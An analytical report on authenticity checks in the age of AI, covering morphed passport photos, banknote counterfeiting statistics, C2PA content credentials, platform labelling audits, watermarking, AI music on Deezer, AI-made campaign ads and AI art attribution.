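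In April 2025 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, proposed in a speech that banks add facial recognition, voice analysis and behavioural checks to detect deepfakes. In July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had defeated voiceprint authentication and that he was alarmed some institutions still accepted a voiceprint to move money. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, replied that this might be something to work on together.

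Barr and Altman were discussing different uses of a voice. A bank can analyse a call for signs of synthesis and treat the result as one reason for suspicion, even if the analysis is often wrong. Accepting a matching voice as sufficient proof of identity is much riskier, because the bank can't control what the caller plays into the phone. A signed credential on the customer's phone, or a call back to a number already on file, doesn't depend on how convincing the voice is.

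### Controlling who takes the photograph

For passports, NIST's main advice is to keep morphs out of the system. The safest way is for an official to photograph the applicant in person. Ngan and Grother also describe secure photo booths, phone apps with defences against false video, and photographers whom the authority has vetted and who send it their pictures directly. They consider booths and apps less trustworthy because nobody watches the photo being taken.

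Applicants spend time and money getting supervised photographs. Ngan and Grother acknowledge that applicants may have to travel far to attend in person, and suggest using town halls and post offices to shorten the journey. The burden would be greatest for people in remote areas and those who find travel difficult.

The alternative is to let people send their own pictures and call in only those a detector flags. In the example of a million applications with 100 morphs, a differential detector would bring in about 10,000 people and miss 28 morphs. Requiring everyone to attend would also stop those 28, but it would take about 35,000 additional visits for each one. If morphs were ten times as common, it would take about 3,500. Agencies can't make this choice well until they know how many morphs they receive, which is a good argument for Ngan's background trials.

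Detectors compare less favourably with supervised photography for first passports, because a differential detector needs a trusted photo and a new applicant may not have one on file. Without one, the office has only a single-image detector, which may miss most morphs made with unfamiliar software. Supervising the photograph for a first passport stops the morph and gives the office a trusted reference for later renewals, although that reference becomes less useful as the person ages. Requiring attendance for first passports and relying on detectors for renewals would avoid many journeys and keep much of the protection.

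Much of the benefit of supervised passport photography goes to other countries. A state that supervises its own passport photographs still has to admit travellers from states that do not. Ngan and Grother suggest that automated gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries with supervised photography. Travellers who had gone in person to be photographed would then face fewer false alarms.

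## What banknote statistics show

Passport offices do not know how many morphed photos they miss, but police and central banks have counted fake banknotes for decades. All counterfeit dollars found in the United States must go to the Secret Service, and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) examines the fakes that turn up in Canada. These records cover an earlier automation of forgery, when scanners and colour printers took over from printing presses in the 1990s.

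### Scanners and colour printers

For most of the twentieth century, a convincing fake required engraved plates and an offset press, a bulky industrial printing machine. *Counterfeiting* (Chant, 2004), a paper for the Bank of Canada, explains that forgers printed long runs and stored the notes before spending them, so police could seize the stock in a raid. With a colour copier or an ink-jet printer, a forger could make a few notes at a time and keep no stock.

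The Secret Service counts fakes that police seized before anyone spent them separately from fakes that somebody accepted, which it calls "passed". Quercioli and Smith found that, excluding fakes from Colombia, digital methods accounted for 14% of passed counterfeit $20 notes in 1995 and 88% in 1998. For $100 notes, the share rose from 12% to 53%, and it was still only 55% in 2004. Between 1995 and 1998, the number of fakes seized for each one passed fell by about 80% for $5, $10 and $20 notes.

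Police seized about 90% of the counterfeit money found in the United States between 1970 and 1985, but only about 20% between 2000 and 2007. Because of digital printing, shops and banks now caught most fakes instead of the police. The public's risk grew much less sharply. Passed fakes rose by only about a third after 1990 relative to the amount of currency in circulation, and the total of seized and passed fakes was well below its level in the 1970s.

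Counterfeiting was worse in Canada than in the United States. By 2000, copiers and ink-jet printers had produced 98% of the fakes detected in Canada, according to Chant. The Bank of Canada reported that the number of fakes passed each year grew by just over 1,250% between 1992 and 2006, and blamed the same machines. The rate peaked in 2004, at 470 fakes per million genuine notes (about one in 2,100) according to lovemoney, a consumer finance site. American forgers could buy the same printers, so cheap printing alone does not explain why counterfeiting became so bad in Canada.

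### Changing the notes

Canada responded to an earlier wave of counterfeiting by replacing its five main notes with multicoloured versions between 1970 and 1976. The rate of passed fakes fell by between 93% and 99%, depending on the note. Quercioli and Smith take this as evidence that fakes circulate mainly because people don't look closely, since anyone can see colour at a glance. But they also point out that colour printing was rare at the time, so the new notes were much more expensive to forge as well as easier to check. Twenty years later colour copiers were common, and colour alone offered little protection.

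Newer features depend on materials that a copier does not reproduce. Euro notes have crisp paper, a watermark and a green number that changes colour when tilted, and the authorities teach people to "feel, look and tilt". US notes of $5 and above have a watermark and a security thread, and most also have colour-shifting ink. Canada began issuing plastic notes in 2011.

The United States introduced a more secure $100 note in 1996. When the Federal Reserve sorted $100 notes that banks had sent in, it found 57 suspected fakes per million in 1996, 21 in 2004 and 8 in 2023, according to *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (Judson, 2025). The rate fell fastest while the new designs were replacing the old ones, and Judson thinks the designs and public education explain at least part of the fall.

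In Canada, the number of counterfeit notes passed fell from 62,418 in 2014 to 16,445 in 2015. Most of the drop was in $20 notes. Canada had begun issuing polymer notes in 2011, but the drop may have been delayed because shops kept accepting the old paper notes, which forgers could still copy.

### How many fakes there are now

The euro area withdrew 444,000 counterfeit notes from circulation in 2025, 20% fewer than in 2024, according to the European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). That is 14 for every million genuine notes. Mitchell, in *Euro Counterfeits Go into Reverse*, gives the 2024 rate as 18 per million and says the number of fakes had been rising since 2021.

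For the United States, Judson estimates that about one note in 80,000 is fake, and at most one in 40,000. In 2006, the US Treasury estimated one in 10,000.

Judson's figure of one in 80,000, or 12.5 per million, is close to the euro figure, but the two measure different things. The European Central Bank divides the number of fakes found during a year by the number of genuine notes. Judson estimates how many fakes are circulating at any one moment, which nobody can count directly.

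One estimate of the value of counterfeit notes in the United States assumes that the notes the Federal Reserve sorts are typical of all notes. Applying the Federal Reserve's detection rates to the currency held in the country gives at most $9.6 million in fakes. This is probably too low, because shops and banks remove most fakes before the notes reach the Federal Reserve. The Secret Service receives about 30 passed fakes for every one that the Federal Reserve finds.

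The other calculation starts from the $102 million in fakes that people in the United States accepted in the 2023 fiscal year:

$$\text{fakes in circulation} = \text{fakes found per year}\times\text{average life in years}.$$

If a fake lasts a month before somebody catches it, about $8.5 million in counterfeits is in circulation at any time, and if it lasts three months, about $25 million is. Judson estimates that the total is most likely $15 million and at most $30 million.

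The result depends heavily on how long fakes last. Judson relies on Secret Service investigators, who find that fakes rarely survive more than a couple of transactions. Chant had unusually good data on one run of high-quality Canadian $100 fakes, because police arrested the makers in 1998 and the supply stopped. He estimated from how quickly recoveries then declined that these fakes lasted slightly more than 12 months on average. Judson considers a year unrealistic for the average US fake and is probably right, but the best fakes may last much longer than average.

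The fall from one in 10,000 to one in 80,000 also probably overstates how much rarer fakes have become, because part of it comes from greater confidence that fakes are short-lived, as Judson acknowledges. Two measures that don't rely on that assumption show considerable but smaller declines. The Federal Reserve's detection rate for $100 notes fell by 64% between 2004 and 2023. The value of passed fakes rose about 2.5 times between the early 2000s and 2023, but currency in circulation more than quadrupled, so the value of passed fakes fell by about 40% relative to currency.

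The US compares less well with the euro area when its figures are converted to the euro area's method. If half of all dollars are abroad, Americans accepted about $89 in fakes during 2023 for every million dollars in domestic circulation. That rate appears to be several times the euro area's, though the comparison is rough because the euro figure counts notes and the dollar figure counts value.

### Why better image generation has not shown up

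Counterfeiting in Germany rose as image generators were becoming good. Coin World's *Circulation of counterfeit euro notes declines in Germany* (2022) reports 19,789 counterfeit notes in the first half of 2022. In the first half of 2024, there were about 38,600.

The types of fakes found suggest other causes for the increases. Euro Security's *Germany* quotes the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, as blaming the 28% rise in 2023 on a few major frauds, mostly with €200 and €500 notes. Around a dozen deals for goods such as jewellery, gold bars and cars accounted for much of that year's losses. The 2024 increase came from very crude fakes, especially of €10 and €20 notes, according to the Bundesbank's *More counterfeit banknotes in circulation*. Total losses fell by 12% that year even though the number of fakes rose.

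The Bundesbank's *Loss arising from counterfeits falls significantly* counts 67,963 fakes in 2025, 6.1% fewer than in 2024, and says that a large proportion were easy to recognise. Many of the fakes have "MovieMoney" or "Prop copy" printed on them and imitate no security feature. The Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeits in circulation* reports 30,007 fakes in the first half of 2026, another small fall, and says that the share of crude ones rose slightly. But the number of counterfeit €100 notes rose 61% from the previous half-year, to 5,043, and the Bundesbank gives no reason.

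The European Central Bank says that most counterfeit euro notes have no security features or only very poor imitations. In the United States, nearly 90% of fake notes of $20 and below are of low quality, and Judson thinks they pass only when the recipient hardly looks. Forgers have little reason to pay for better images if they can spend notes marked "MovieMoney".

Forgers who want a good picture of a banknote have never needed software to invent one, because the design is public and a scanner could copy it in 1995. The hard part is making the paper, thread and ink, and an image generator doesn't help with those.

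A machine will probably check a counterfeit note soon after a cashier accepts it, because banks and other cash handlers sort notes in bulk. The European Central Bank says that the machines that have passed its tests identify counterfeits reliably, so each deposit is another chance to detect a fake.

Somebody also has to spend every note. Judson explains that a shop or dealer might accept one batch of fakes but will then be wary of whoever supplied it, so forgers must spread their notes ever more widely. They also have to carry them, and a million dollars in $100 notes weighs about 20 pounds. In Quercioli and Smith's model, fakes become far more common when each forger can make and pass more of them. AI does very little to increase how many paper notes a forger can make and pass.

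None of the European Central Bank's or the Bundesbank's announcements for 2025 and 2026 mentions AI, and neither does Judson's paper. The governor's message in the Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2025* lists AI among the subjects of international talks but doesn't connect it with counterfeiting. This is only weak evidence that AI has had no effect on counterfeiting, because the central banks have not said that they looked for an effect and found none.

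### Canada's new surge

Canada is the main exception to the recent decline. The RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency* (2026) shows that passed fakes rose by 88% and seizures tripled in 2025, though that year's figures are provisional.

| Year | Passed | Seized | Seized for each fake passed | Share printed on offset presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 62,418 | 13,960 | 0.2 | 0.3% |
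| 2017 | 22,794 | 23,836 | 1.0 | 29% |
| 2020 | 18,965 | 6,355 | 0.3 | 31% |
| 2022 | 15,332 | 53,630 | 3.5 | 79% |
| 2024 | 22,478 | 46,988 | 2.1 | 72% |
| 2025 | 42,175 | 143,004 | 3.4 | 60% |

The last column, which combines passed and seized notes, shows a reversal of the 1990s trend. Offset presses had almost disappeared from Canadian counterfeiting by 2014 but now produce most of the fakes. Police are again seizing more counterfeit notes than the public accepts, as one would expect if forgers are again printing long runs and storing them.

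Ink-jet fakes also increased about sevenfold in 2025, to 66,576, so the old presses do not account for the whole surge. The RCMP classifies fakes by printing method, not by the software used to prepare the artwork, so its figures would not show whether any of these forgers had used AI.

Reports differ on how good the new fakes are. The Canadian Press' *Significant increase in the circulation of counterfeit bills in retail stores* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Retail Council of Canada called them nearly impossible to detect, even for a trained eye. Two months later, Nanaimo RCMP's *RCMP warn of counterfeit $50 and $100 bills circulating in community* (2026) described a batch of "high-quality" $50 and $100 fakes in British Columbia. All of them had the same serial number, and the holographic stripe peeled off. A cashier who sees one note for two seconds may well miss both flaws,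 but a bank clerk with several of the notes could spot the repeated number at once.

Even after the surge, counterfeiting in Canada is far below its peak. The Bank of Canada put the rate at 9 per million in 2024, against a target of no more than 30. If the rate rose in proportion to the number of fakes passed, it reached about 17 per million in 2025, a little above the euro area's. A new $20 note with stronger security features is due in early 2027.

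### Other explanations for the low numbers

The amount of cash in circulation has not fallen, although people may be using less of it. Kommersant's *ЦБ* (2026) reports that cash in circulation in Russia grew by 7.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while detected fakes fell by 21%, to 1,290. Canada's stock of notes grew by 2% in 2025, when passed fakes nearly doubled.

But cash in circulation includes cash that people keep at home and never spend. Judson notes that demand for dollars jumps in uncertain times, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hoarding lowers the measured rate of counterfeiting by adding genuine notes to the total without giving forgers more chances to pass fakes. The number of fakes per cash payment would be a better measure, and Quercioli and Smith show that it can give a different result. Between 1990 and 2007, Americans accepted an average of 72 fake $20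 notes a year for every million in circulation, and 81 fake $100 notes. These rates are similar, but a $20 note changes hands much more often than a $100 note, so the gap per transaction is wider. Without similar figures for recent years, we can't rule out that a decline in cash payments explains part of the fall.

Policing matters when a single group makes a lot of good fakes. Recoveries of the Canadian $100 fakes that Chant studied peaked at about the time of the arrests and then declined steadily. It is less clear that policing explains the national trend. The RCMP launched a national strategy in 2007, with dedicated teams in Montreal, Toronto and Vancouver. By then, according to the Bank of Canada's *Anti-Counterfeiting Connections* (2007), counterfeiting had already been falling for two years, so the teams can't have started the decline, though they may have helped it continue.

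The best fakes may never enter the statistics. Quercioli and Smith describe one counterfeit $100 note, the "Supernote", that banks cannot detect. The Federal Reserve's sorting provides a partial check, because it examines notes that banks have already accepted. If more fakes were fooling the banks, the Federal Reserve should be finding more of them, but it is finding fewer. This check misses only fakes that also deceive the Federal Reserve, and Judson assumes there are none.

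A note can also take years to reach a central bank. In 2001 the Bank of Canada was sorting the average $100 note only once every ten years. An excellent new fake could circulate for a long time before appearing in such data, so the 2025 figures are a better measure of ordinary counterfeiting than of the best recent fakes.

The US figures also omit most dollar counterfeiting abroad, where other countries' police are responsible and at least half of all dollars are held. The Bank of Russia's *One counterfeit per one million banknotes* (2026) reports that fake roubles fell by 20% in 2025 but fake foreign notes rose by 44%, to 2,703, mainly because of counterfeit dollars. This number is small, but it moved in the opposite direction from the domestic one.

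### What keeping fakes rare costs

Issuers have kept fakes rare partly by spending far more than the public loses. According to the Bank of Canada's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada*, developing its first plastic notes cost close to $20 million. Banks, shops and the vending and gaming industries spent about another $100 million adapting their machines. The fakes passed in 2018 had a face value of $1.9 million in total. Quercioli and Smith suggest that the United States may spend about $1.5 billion a year on preventing counterfeiting, compared with public losses of $80 million in 2011. Losses would presumably be much higher without these measures, so the comparison does not show that the spending is wasteful.

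Some of the cost also pays for other benefits, such as durability. Canada's plastic notes cost 23 cents each, compared with 10 cents for paper notes, but last at least 3.5 times as long, so they cost less per year of use.

The public, by contrast, puts very little effort into checking notes. Quercioli and Smith infer from the rate of passed fakes that the marginal cost of checking peaks at about a quarter of a cent for a $100 note.

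Banknotes work only while people trust them. In 2001 Canadians detected 46,649 fake $100 notes, when about 160 million genuine ones were in circulation, or about 3,400 for every fake detected. Yet after news reports about a forgery ring in Windsor, Ontario, 15% of retailers between Windsor and Montreal put up signs refusing $50 or $100 notes.

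## Signed records and content labels in use

Central banks can build evidence of authenticity into every genuine banknote because they make them all. Nobody can do the same for all photographs, recordings and songs, which come from millions of makers. Instead, some camera makers and software companies attach signed records to files, while AI companies and online platforms mark or label AI-generated material. Both methods depend on several companies doing their part, and audits since 2025 have found that the information often doesn't reach the viewer.

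### From capture to display

A Content Credential is a signed provenance record standardised by the industry coalition C2PA. When a camera that supports it takes a picture, the camera's software writes assertions about the picture, such as when and how it originated. The software also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file's content, and signs the assertions and hash together. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the resulting package a manifest.

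The signature normally belongs to the company that made the camera or the software. The file includes a certificate, of the same type that websites use, to show that the signing key belongs to that company. C2PA (2025) chose established standards like this one to make adoption easier. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) describes an optional addition that lets photographers or publishers prove their own identity.

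When somebody edits the picture, software that supports the format adds a new manifest with a new hash and keeps the earlier manifests in the file as its history. C2PA has a separate type of manifest for changes that affect only the record, such as deleting an assertion. Software that doesn't support the format may drop the record, or leave it attached with a hash that no longer matches.

To validate the credential, a program checks the signature, looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers, and recomputes the hash. Websites differ in how much they then show the viewer. A social media platform may show a short label or nothing, while a dedicated verification site can show the whole history, with thumbnails of earlier versions and an outline of the edited area.

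### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. C2PA defines authenticity in this narrow sense, as a set of facts that software can verify "as not having been tampered with". A camera signs a picture of a staged scene just as it signs any other picture. A missing credential proves nothing, because most files have never had one.

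In the 2026 Microsoft study, Young and colleagues examined how often a check could justify high confidence under favourable conditions. They assumed that a company generates and signs the media in a secure data centre and adds two backups. One is an invisible watermark that points to a stored copy of the credential. The other is a fingerprint, a code computed from the content that stays much the same after small edits. Checking the signature, watermark and fingerprint can produce 60 combinations of results, and only 20 of them justify high confidence.

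In each of those 20 combinations, either the file still has its valid credential or the watermark leads to a stored credential whose hash matches the file. The watermark can therefore make up for a credential that a platform has stripped, but if the platform has also compressed the picture, the hash will no longer match. Some combinations are much more common than others, so 20 in 60 is not a success rate.

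Signing is harder to secure on a device that a forger may own. The administrators of a data centre have good reason to protect its signing keys, whereas the owner of a personal computer can alter any program on it. Phones are better protected than personal computers, and cameras vary. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't support high-confidence results unless it has secure hardware. Credentials are therefore most reliable for AI images made in the cloud and less reliable for photographs taken in the field, where people may need the proof most. C2PA now issues certificates that state how secure the signing device is, but when the study appeared there was no guidance on showing this to viewers.

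Even an accurate credential can mislead. If a photographer uses an AI tool to erase a speck of dust from a picture, its credential will correctly record that AI modified part of it. A platform that shortens this to "AI-generated" makes a real photograph look fake, and Young and colleagues warn that people could exploit this to discredit genuine pictures. Showing the edited area would let viewers judge whether the change mattered.

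### Nikon's revoked certificates

On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) announced an authenticity service for its Z6III camera. Photographer Adam Horshack then discovered that the camera could put a valid Nikon signature on an image that should not have received one. Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it told users that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

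The flaw was in the camera, so nobody had to break the mathematics of digital signatures. A checker could still correctly conclude that a valid signature came from a Nikon camera, but could no longer infer anything about the picture. The passport offices that accepted morphed photos had a similar problem, because their signatures were also real.

Revocation works only if checkers act on it. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other verification sites still accepted the false images. Both it and PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that Nikon could not repair the damage by itself. C2PA's trusted time stamps keep a signature verifiable after its certificate expires, but they could not separate genuine images from false ones here because the camera had signed both while its certificate was valid. Any site that honoured the revocation would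 also have to reject honest photographers' signatures from those weeks.

Other manufacturers have continued with signed records. In May 2026, Canon began offering news organisations a system that issues certificates, adds time stamps and verifies a picture's history (Canon, 2026). The system works with two camera models, and Canon launched it first in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

### Whether platforms keep and show the records

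In 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to several social platforms. According to the copy of the Post's report in the AI Incident Database, none of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed anything, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to open.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger audit in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own tools. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, replied that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally, and that he expected more platforms to display it within months.

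Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a second audit from March 2026, found some improvement. It used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The last column of the table is calculated from its results, assuming that 10% of all uploads are AI-generated and that the platform never labels genuine material by mistake.

| Platform | AI items labelled | Share of unlabelled items that would be AI |
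|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | 4% |
| Pinterest | 67% | 4% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5% |
| TikTok | About 33% | 7% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 9% |

On Instagram, then, the absence of a label would tell a viewer almost nothing.

These were also easy cases, since the items came from well-known companies and nobody was trying to hide their origin. Both audits used only AI-generated items, so they could not measure the false reject rate, here the share of genuine pictures that a platform labels as AI.

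Some of the failures happened because companies use different marks. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta AI records an image's origin in a standard metadata field. Instagram recognised some of these images as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. If those platforms started reading the field, they would label more images correctly, but labels would also be easier to abuse, because this metadata is unsigned and anyone can edit it.

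### Watermarks in use

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, so it can survive when a platform strips the metadata. Google's SynthID was one of the first watermarking systems that a large company deployed. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, reports that Meta, TikTok and others introduced tools for recognising AI content in mid-2026.

Invisible marks survive ordinary handling better than determined attacks. Young and colleagues cite the winning entry in a 2024 public contest, which removed image watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality, and a study that did the same for audio. Visible marks offer even less protection. Tools for removing the logo from videos made with OpenAI's Sora 2 were widespread by October 2025. For text, Young and colleagues cite research on SynthID as evidence that rewording weakens any watermark and that short passages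 are hard to check. These findings agree with the theorems on watermark removal, but the contest and the studies tested particular schemes and did not measure how often people remove marks in practice.

People also need a way to check for the mark. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes 243 tests from August 2026. Seven providers appeared to have no dedicated public detector, although the law seemed to require one. Among the providers that had a detector, only one company's tool recognised every image its own generator made. Attackers can use a public detector's answers to learn how to defeat the mark, so Young and colleagues advise companies to add safeguards, such as multiple watermarks, before opening a detector to everyone.

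Text watermarks have recently reached ordinary users. According to Papercheck (2026), a vendor's blog, Anthropic watermarks text from models released since 2 August 2026, but as of later that month, universities and students had no tool to check for the watermark. According to one leading AI developer's documentation, cited in the training module *A flag is not a verdict*, the developer's mark means only that the model may have processed the text. Text can therefore carry the same mark whether the writer accepted a suggested rewording or had the model write everything.

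### AI music on Deezer

Deezer, a music streaming service, runs its own detector on recordings rather than relying on uploaders or AI companies to mark their tracks. Wendel (2026), writing for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on peak days is more than half of all uploads. Deezer has labelled such music since June 2025 and excludes it from recommendations. By August 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million tracks and planned to let users remove AI music from their search results before the end of the year.

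AI-generated tracks attract only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. The fraud consists of faking the plays that determine royalties, so it would still be fraud if the uploader declared that AI had made the song. Deezer excludes the manipulated streams it detects from royalty payments. This reduces what the fraudster can earn, which a label alone may not do.

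The announcement gives no error rates for the detector. Deezer says it recognises music from the most prolific generators and has made progress on unfamiliar ones, but its counts can include only the tracks it detected. The high share of AI-generated uploads makes each flag more likely to be correct. If half of uploads are AI-generated, and the detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of human recordings, 99% of its flags are correct. It would still mislabel about 900 tracks on a day with 90,000 human-made uploads, and each musician affected would lose recommendations.

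Listeners could hardly identify AI music themselves. In a 2025 survey that Deezer commissioned from the polling company Ipsos, 97% of participants failed a blind test of two AI songs and one real one. If passing meant judging all three correctly, guessing by coin toss would have produced a lower failure rate of 87.5%. A year later, Wendel (2026) reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, while Deezer's data showed that 57% of people had some. If the two figures described the same people, at least 31% would have had AI music without realising it.

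### AI-made campaign videos

Political advertisers in the United States mostly left their AI videos unlabelled in 2026. Before the November midterm elections, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks election advertising, counted videos made at least partly with AI. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) gives the early results, and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), published in Fortune, reports the October count.

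| Count published or ending | Videos found | Spending | Videos without disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | Not given |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million | Over 70% |

The group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns. After the midterms, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put the 2026 total at $187 million.

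The researchers found videos by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and examining advertisements. They call the result an undercount, because nobody can always tell whether an advertiser used AI. Searching for disclaimers also made labelled videos easier to find, so the true share without disclosure was probably higher than they measured.

Undisclosed use of AI is not necessarily deceptive. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, such as a picture of a handshake, but others used it to fabricate an opponent's words. A video from Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, delivering a monologue about God and gender that he never gave. Labelling such a video may not remove its effect. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the research group, told Fortune that false claims may influence voters even when they recognise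 the video as AI.

No federal rule requires AI-generated political ads to carry a label. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) attributes the missing labels to a patchwork of state laws. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that such laws had not stopped campaigns from leaving labels out.

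### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form, as far as is technically feasible. EBU Spotlight describes the labelling duty more broadly, as covering all AI-generated or modified content, and dates it from 2 August 2026. Companies that break the marking duty risk fines of up to 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

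California is introducing its duties in stages. Young and colleagues give this timetable, as it stood in January 2026.

- From August 2026, providers must put a hidden mark in AI-generated images, audio and video, offer users a visible one, and give the public a tool for detecting their content.
- From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data in what people upload, keep it where technically feasible, and show it to users.
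- From January 2028, makers of cameras, phones and recorders must let buyers of new devices attach provenance data to what they capture.

At the beginning of December 2026, California required AI companies to mark their output, but platforms would not have to preserve and display the marks for another month. Many of the failures the audits found were in how platforms preserved and displayed marks, so repeating the audits in 2027 would be a useful test of the law.

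The California law also requires marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", again as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues object that no such mark exists. They also worry that platforms could satisfy the law's wording by showing unsigned metadata, which would make edited dates and origins look official.

### Marking fakes or signing originals

Forgers remove the marks that honest people leave in place, or use software that adds none. Young and colleagues accept this objection. They expect malicious content from open-source models to carry no disclosure, and think that criminals and governments with enough skill can defeat credentials, watermarks and fingerprints. Checkers have to rely on detectors for unmarked material. Microsoft's detectors might be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, but the fakes they miss may do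 more harm because people trust the detectors.

Marking can still be useful against people who make little effort. People successfully spend counterfeit notes printed with "MovieMoney" in German shops, and somebody who shares a misleading AI picture may be just as careless about leaving the mark on it. Marking can also work on organisations with something to lose. A regulator can find and fine a political campaign, and Deezer can withhold royalties from an uploader, but an anonymous forger abroad may ignore both. The low rate of disclosure in campaign videos therefore seems to reflect a gap in the law and its enforcement more than a limit of the technology.

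The other reply is that the real purpose of signing is to prove what is genuine. This reverses the incentives, since an honest photographer wants to sign and a forger can't produce the signature without stealing a key or compromising a device. Young and colleagues argue that a signature on the original file is the only dependable defence against claims that a real picture is fake. They expect attention to shift from labelling synthetic material to certifying what is authentic as more cameras and phones support signing.

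Signing originals is a better aim than marking fakes for evidence that people will later dispute, but it needs more cooperation. Enough devices must sign securely, platforms must keep the records, and viewers must understand them. The Nikon case and the audits show problems with the first two requirements. A newspaper that receives files directly from its own photographers avoids most of these problems, because it controls the equipment and no social platform handles the files. Signing will therefore probably benefit newsrooms, and perhaps insurers or courts, before it benefits people scrolling through a feed.

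### Genuine material without a signature

As signing spreads, honest people who cannot sign may find it harder to be believed, as the model of unsigned political recordings predicted. Young and colleagues expect a similar effect if viewers get used to seeing credentials, and give the example of citizens who record human rights abuses without formal provenance tools.

A bystander with an older phone or no internet connection may be unable to sign a recording. A witness in danger may prefer not to attach a record of when and how the recording was made. C2PA does not require a signer to name the person holding the camera, which reduces the risk of identifying the witness but may not remove it. Platforms can also strip the credential from a signed picture.

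Young and colleagues propose that public tools display only high-confidence results by default, so that viewers do not trust weak evidence. Under that rule, a tool would show no result for most genuine pictures today. The researchers suggest that, if people become suspicious of unsigned material, the tools could display a notice that a file's origin can't be established. Investigators could then consult weaker signals, such as a partial fingerprint match, and compare the recording with other evidence of the event.

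## Cases from the art market

Buyers of old masters rely on three kinds of evidence, which Sula describes in *New Tools for Old Problems*: an expert's judgment of the style, scientific tests of the materials, and provenance, the record of past owners. Paintings by artists such as Caravaggio and Raphael have no digital signature that software could check, as it can with a signed photograph. Software can now judge style from a photograph, and chatbots can write convincing invoices and certificates in seconds, but neither ability helps a forger get the 400-year-old paint needed to pass tests of the materials.

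### The de Brécy Tondo

The de Brécy Tondo is a round painting of the Virgin and Child. Its figures look almost exactly like those in Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*, and scholars have argued for 40 years about whether he painted the tondo too. In January 2023 researchers at the University of Bradford announced that he had, after comparing the two pictures with face recognition software. According to Scientific American's *Mystery Portrait May Be a Raphael, Artificial Intelligence Suggests*, the software rated the two Madonnas' faces 97% similar and the two children's faces 86% similar. Other accounts give a single figure of 95%.

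Art Recognition, a Swiss company that sells AI analyses of paintings, then ran its own software on the Tondo. The company's *Raphael* reports an 85% probability that Raphael did not paint it.

The two numbers measure different things. Face recognition software tolerates differences between pictures of the same face, which is why morphed passport photos can fool it. So it should also find a close match between a face by Raphael and another painter's careful copy of it. Popovici makes this objection in *Two A.I. Models Produced Different Results When Authenticating a Raphael Painting*. She founded Art Recognition and has a commercial interest in the dispute, but she reports that Hassan Ugail, who led the Bradford work, saw some merit in the point. His team had not tested known copies of Raphael or Madonnas by other painters, so nobody knew how often a copy would score 95%.

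A very close match with the *Sistine Madonna* may count against attributing the Tondo to Raphael. The art historian Cammy Brothers told Scientific American that it is not "in any interesting way a variation" on the *Sistine Madonna*, and she considers it a later copy.

### The Badminton House "Lute Player"

Three versions of Caravaggio's *The Lute Player* survive. Nobody disputes that the one in the Hermitage in St Petersburg is his. The other two are named after former or present owners, the Wildenstein family and Badminton House in England. In 1990 Keith Christiansen, a curator at the Metropolitan Museum in New York, judged the Wildenstein picture an original and the Badminton picture a copy. Sotheby's sold the Badminton picture for £750 in 1969 and for £71,000 in 2001, neither time as a Caravaggio.

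In September 2025 Art Recognition contradicted both of Christiansen's judgments. It gave the Badminton picture an 85.7% probability of being by Caravaggio (The Irish Times, *AI analysis finds €81,000 painting dismissed as copy*, 2025) and the Wildenstein picture 38% (Art Recognition, *Caravaggio’s Lute Player*).

Christiansen's best-known rejection of the Badminton picture came in 2007, long before the AI analysis, when he wrote to one of the owners that no modern scholar would ever entertain the idea that Caravaggio painted it. He declined to comment in 2025. Sotheby's told Hyperallergic that it saw no reason to question its own cataloguing of the painting (*AI Company Says It Has Outsmarted Caravaggio Experts*).

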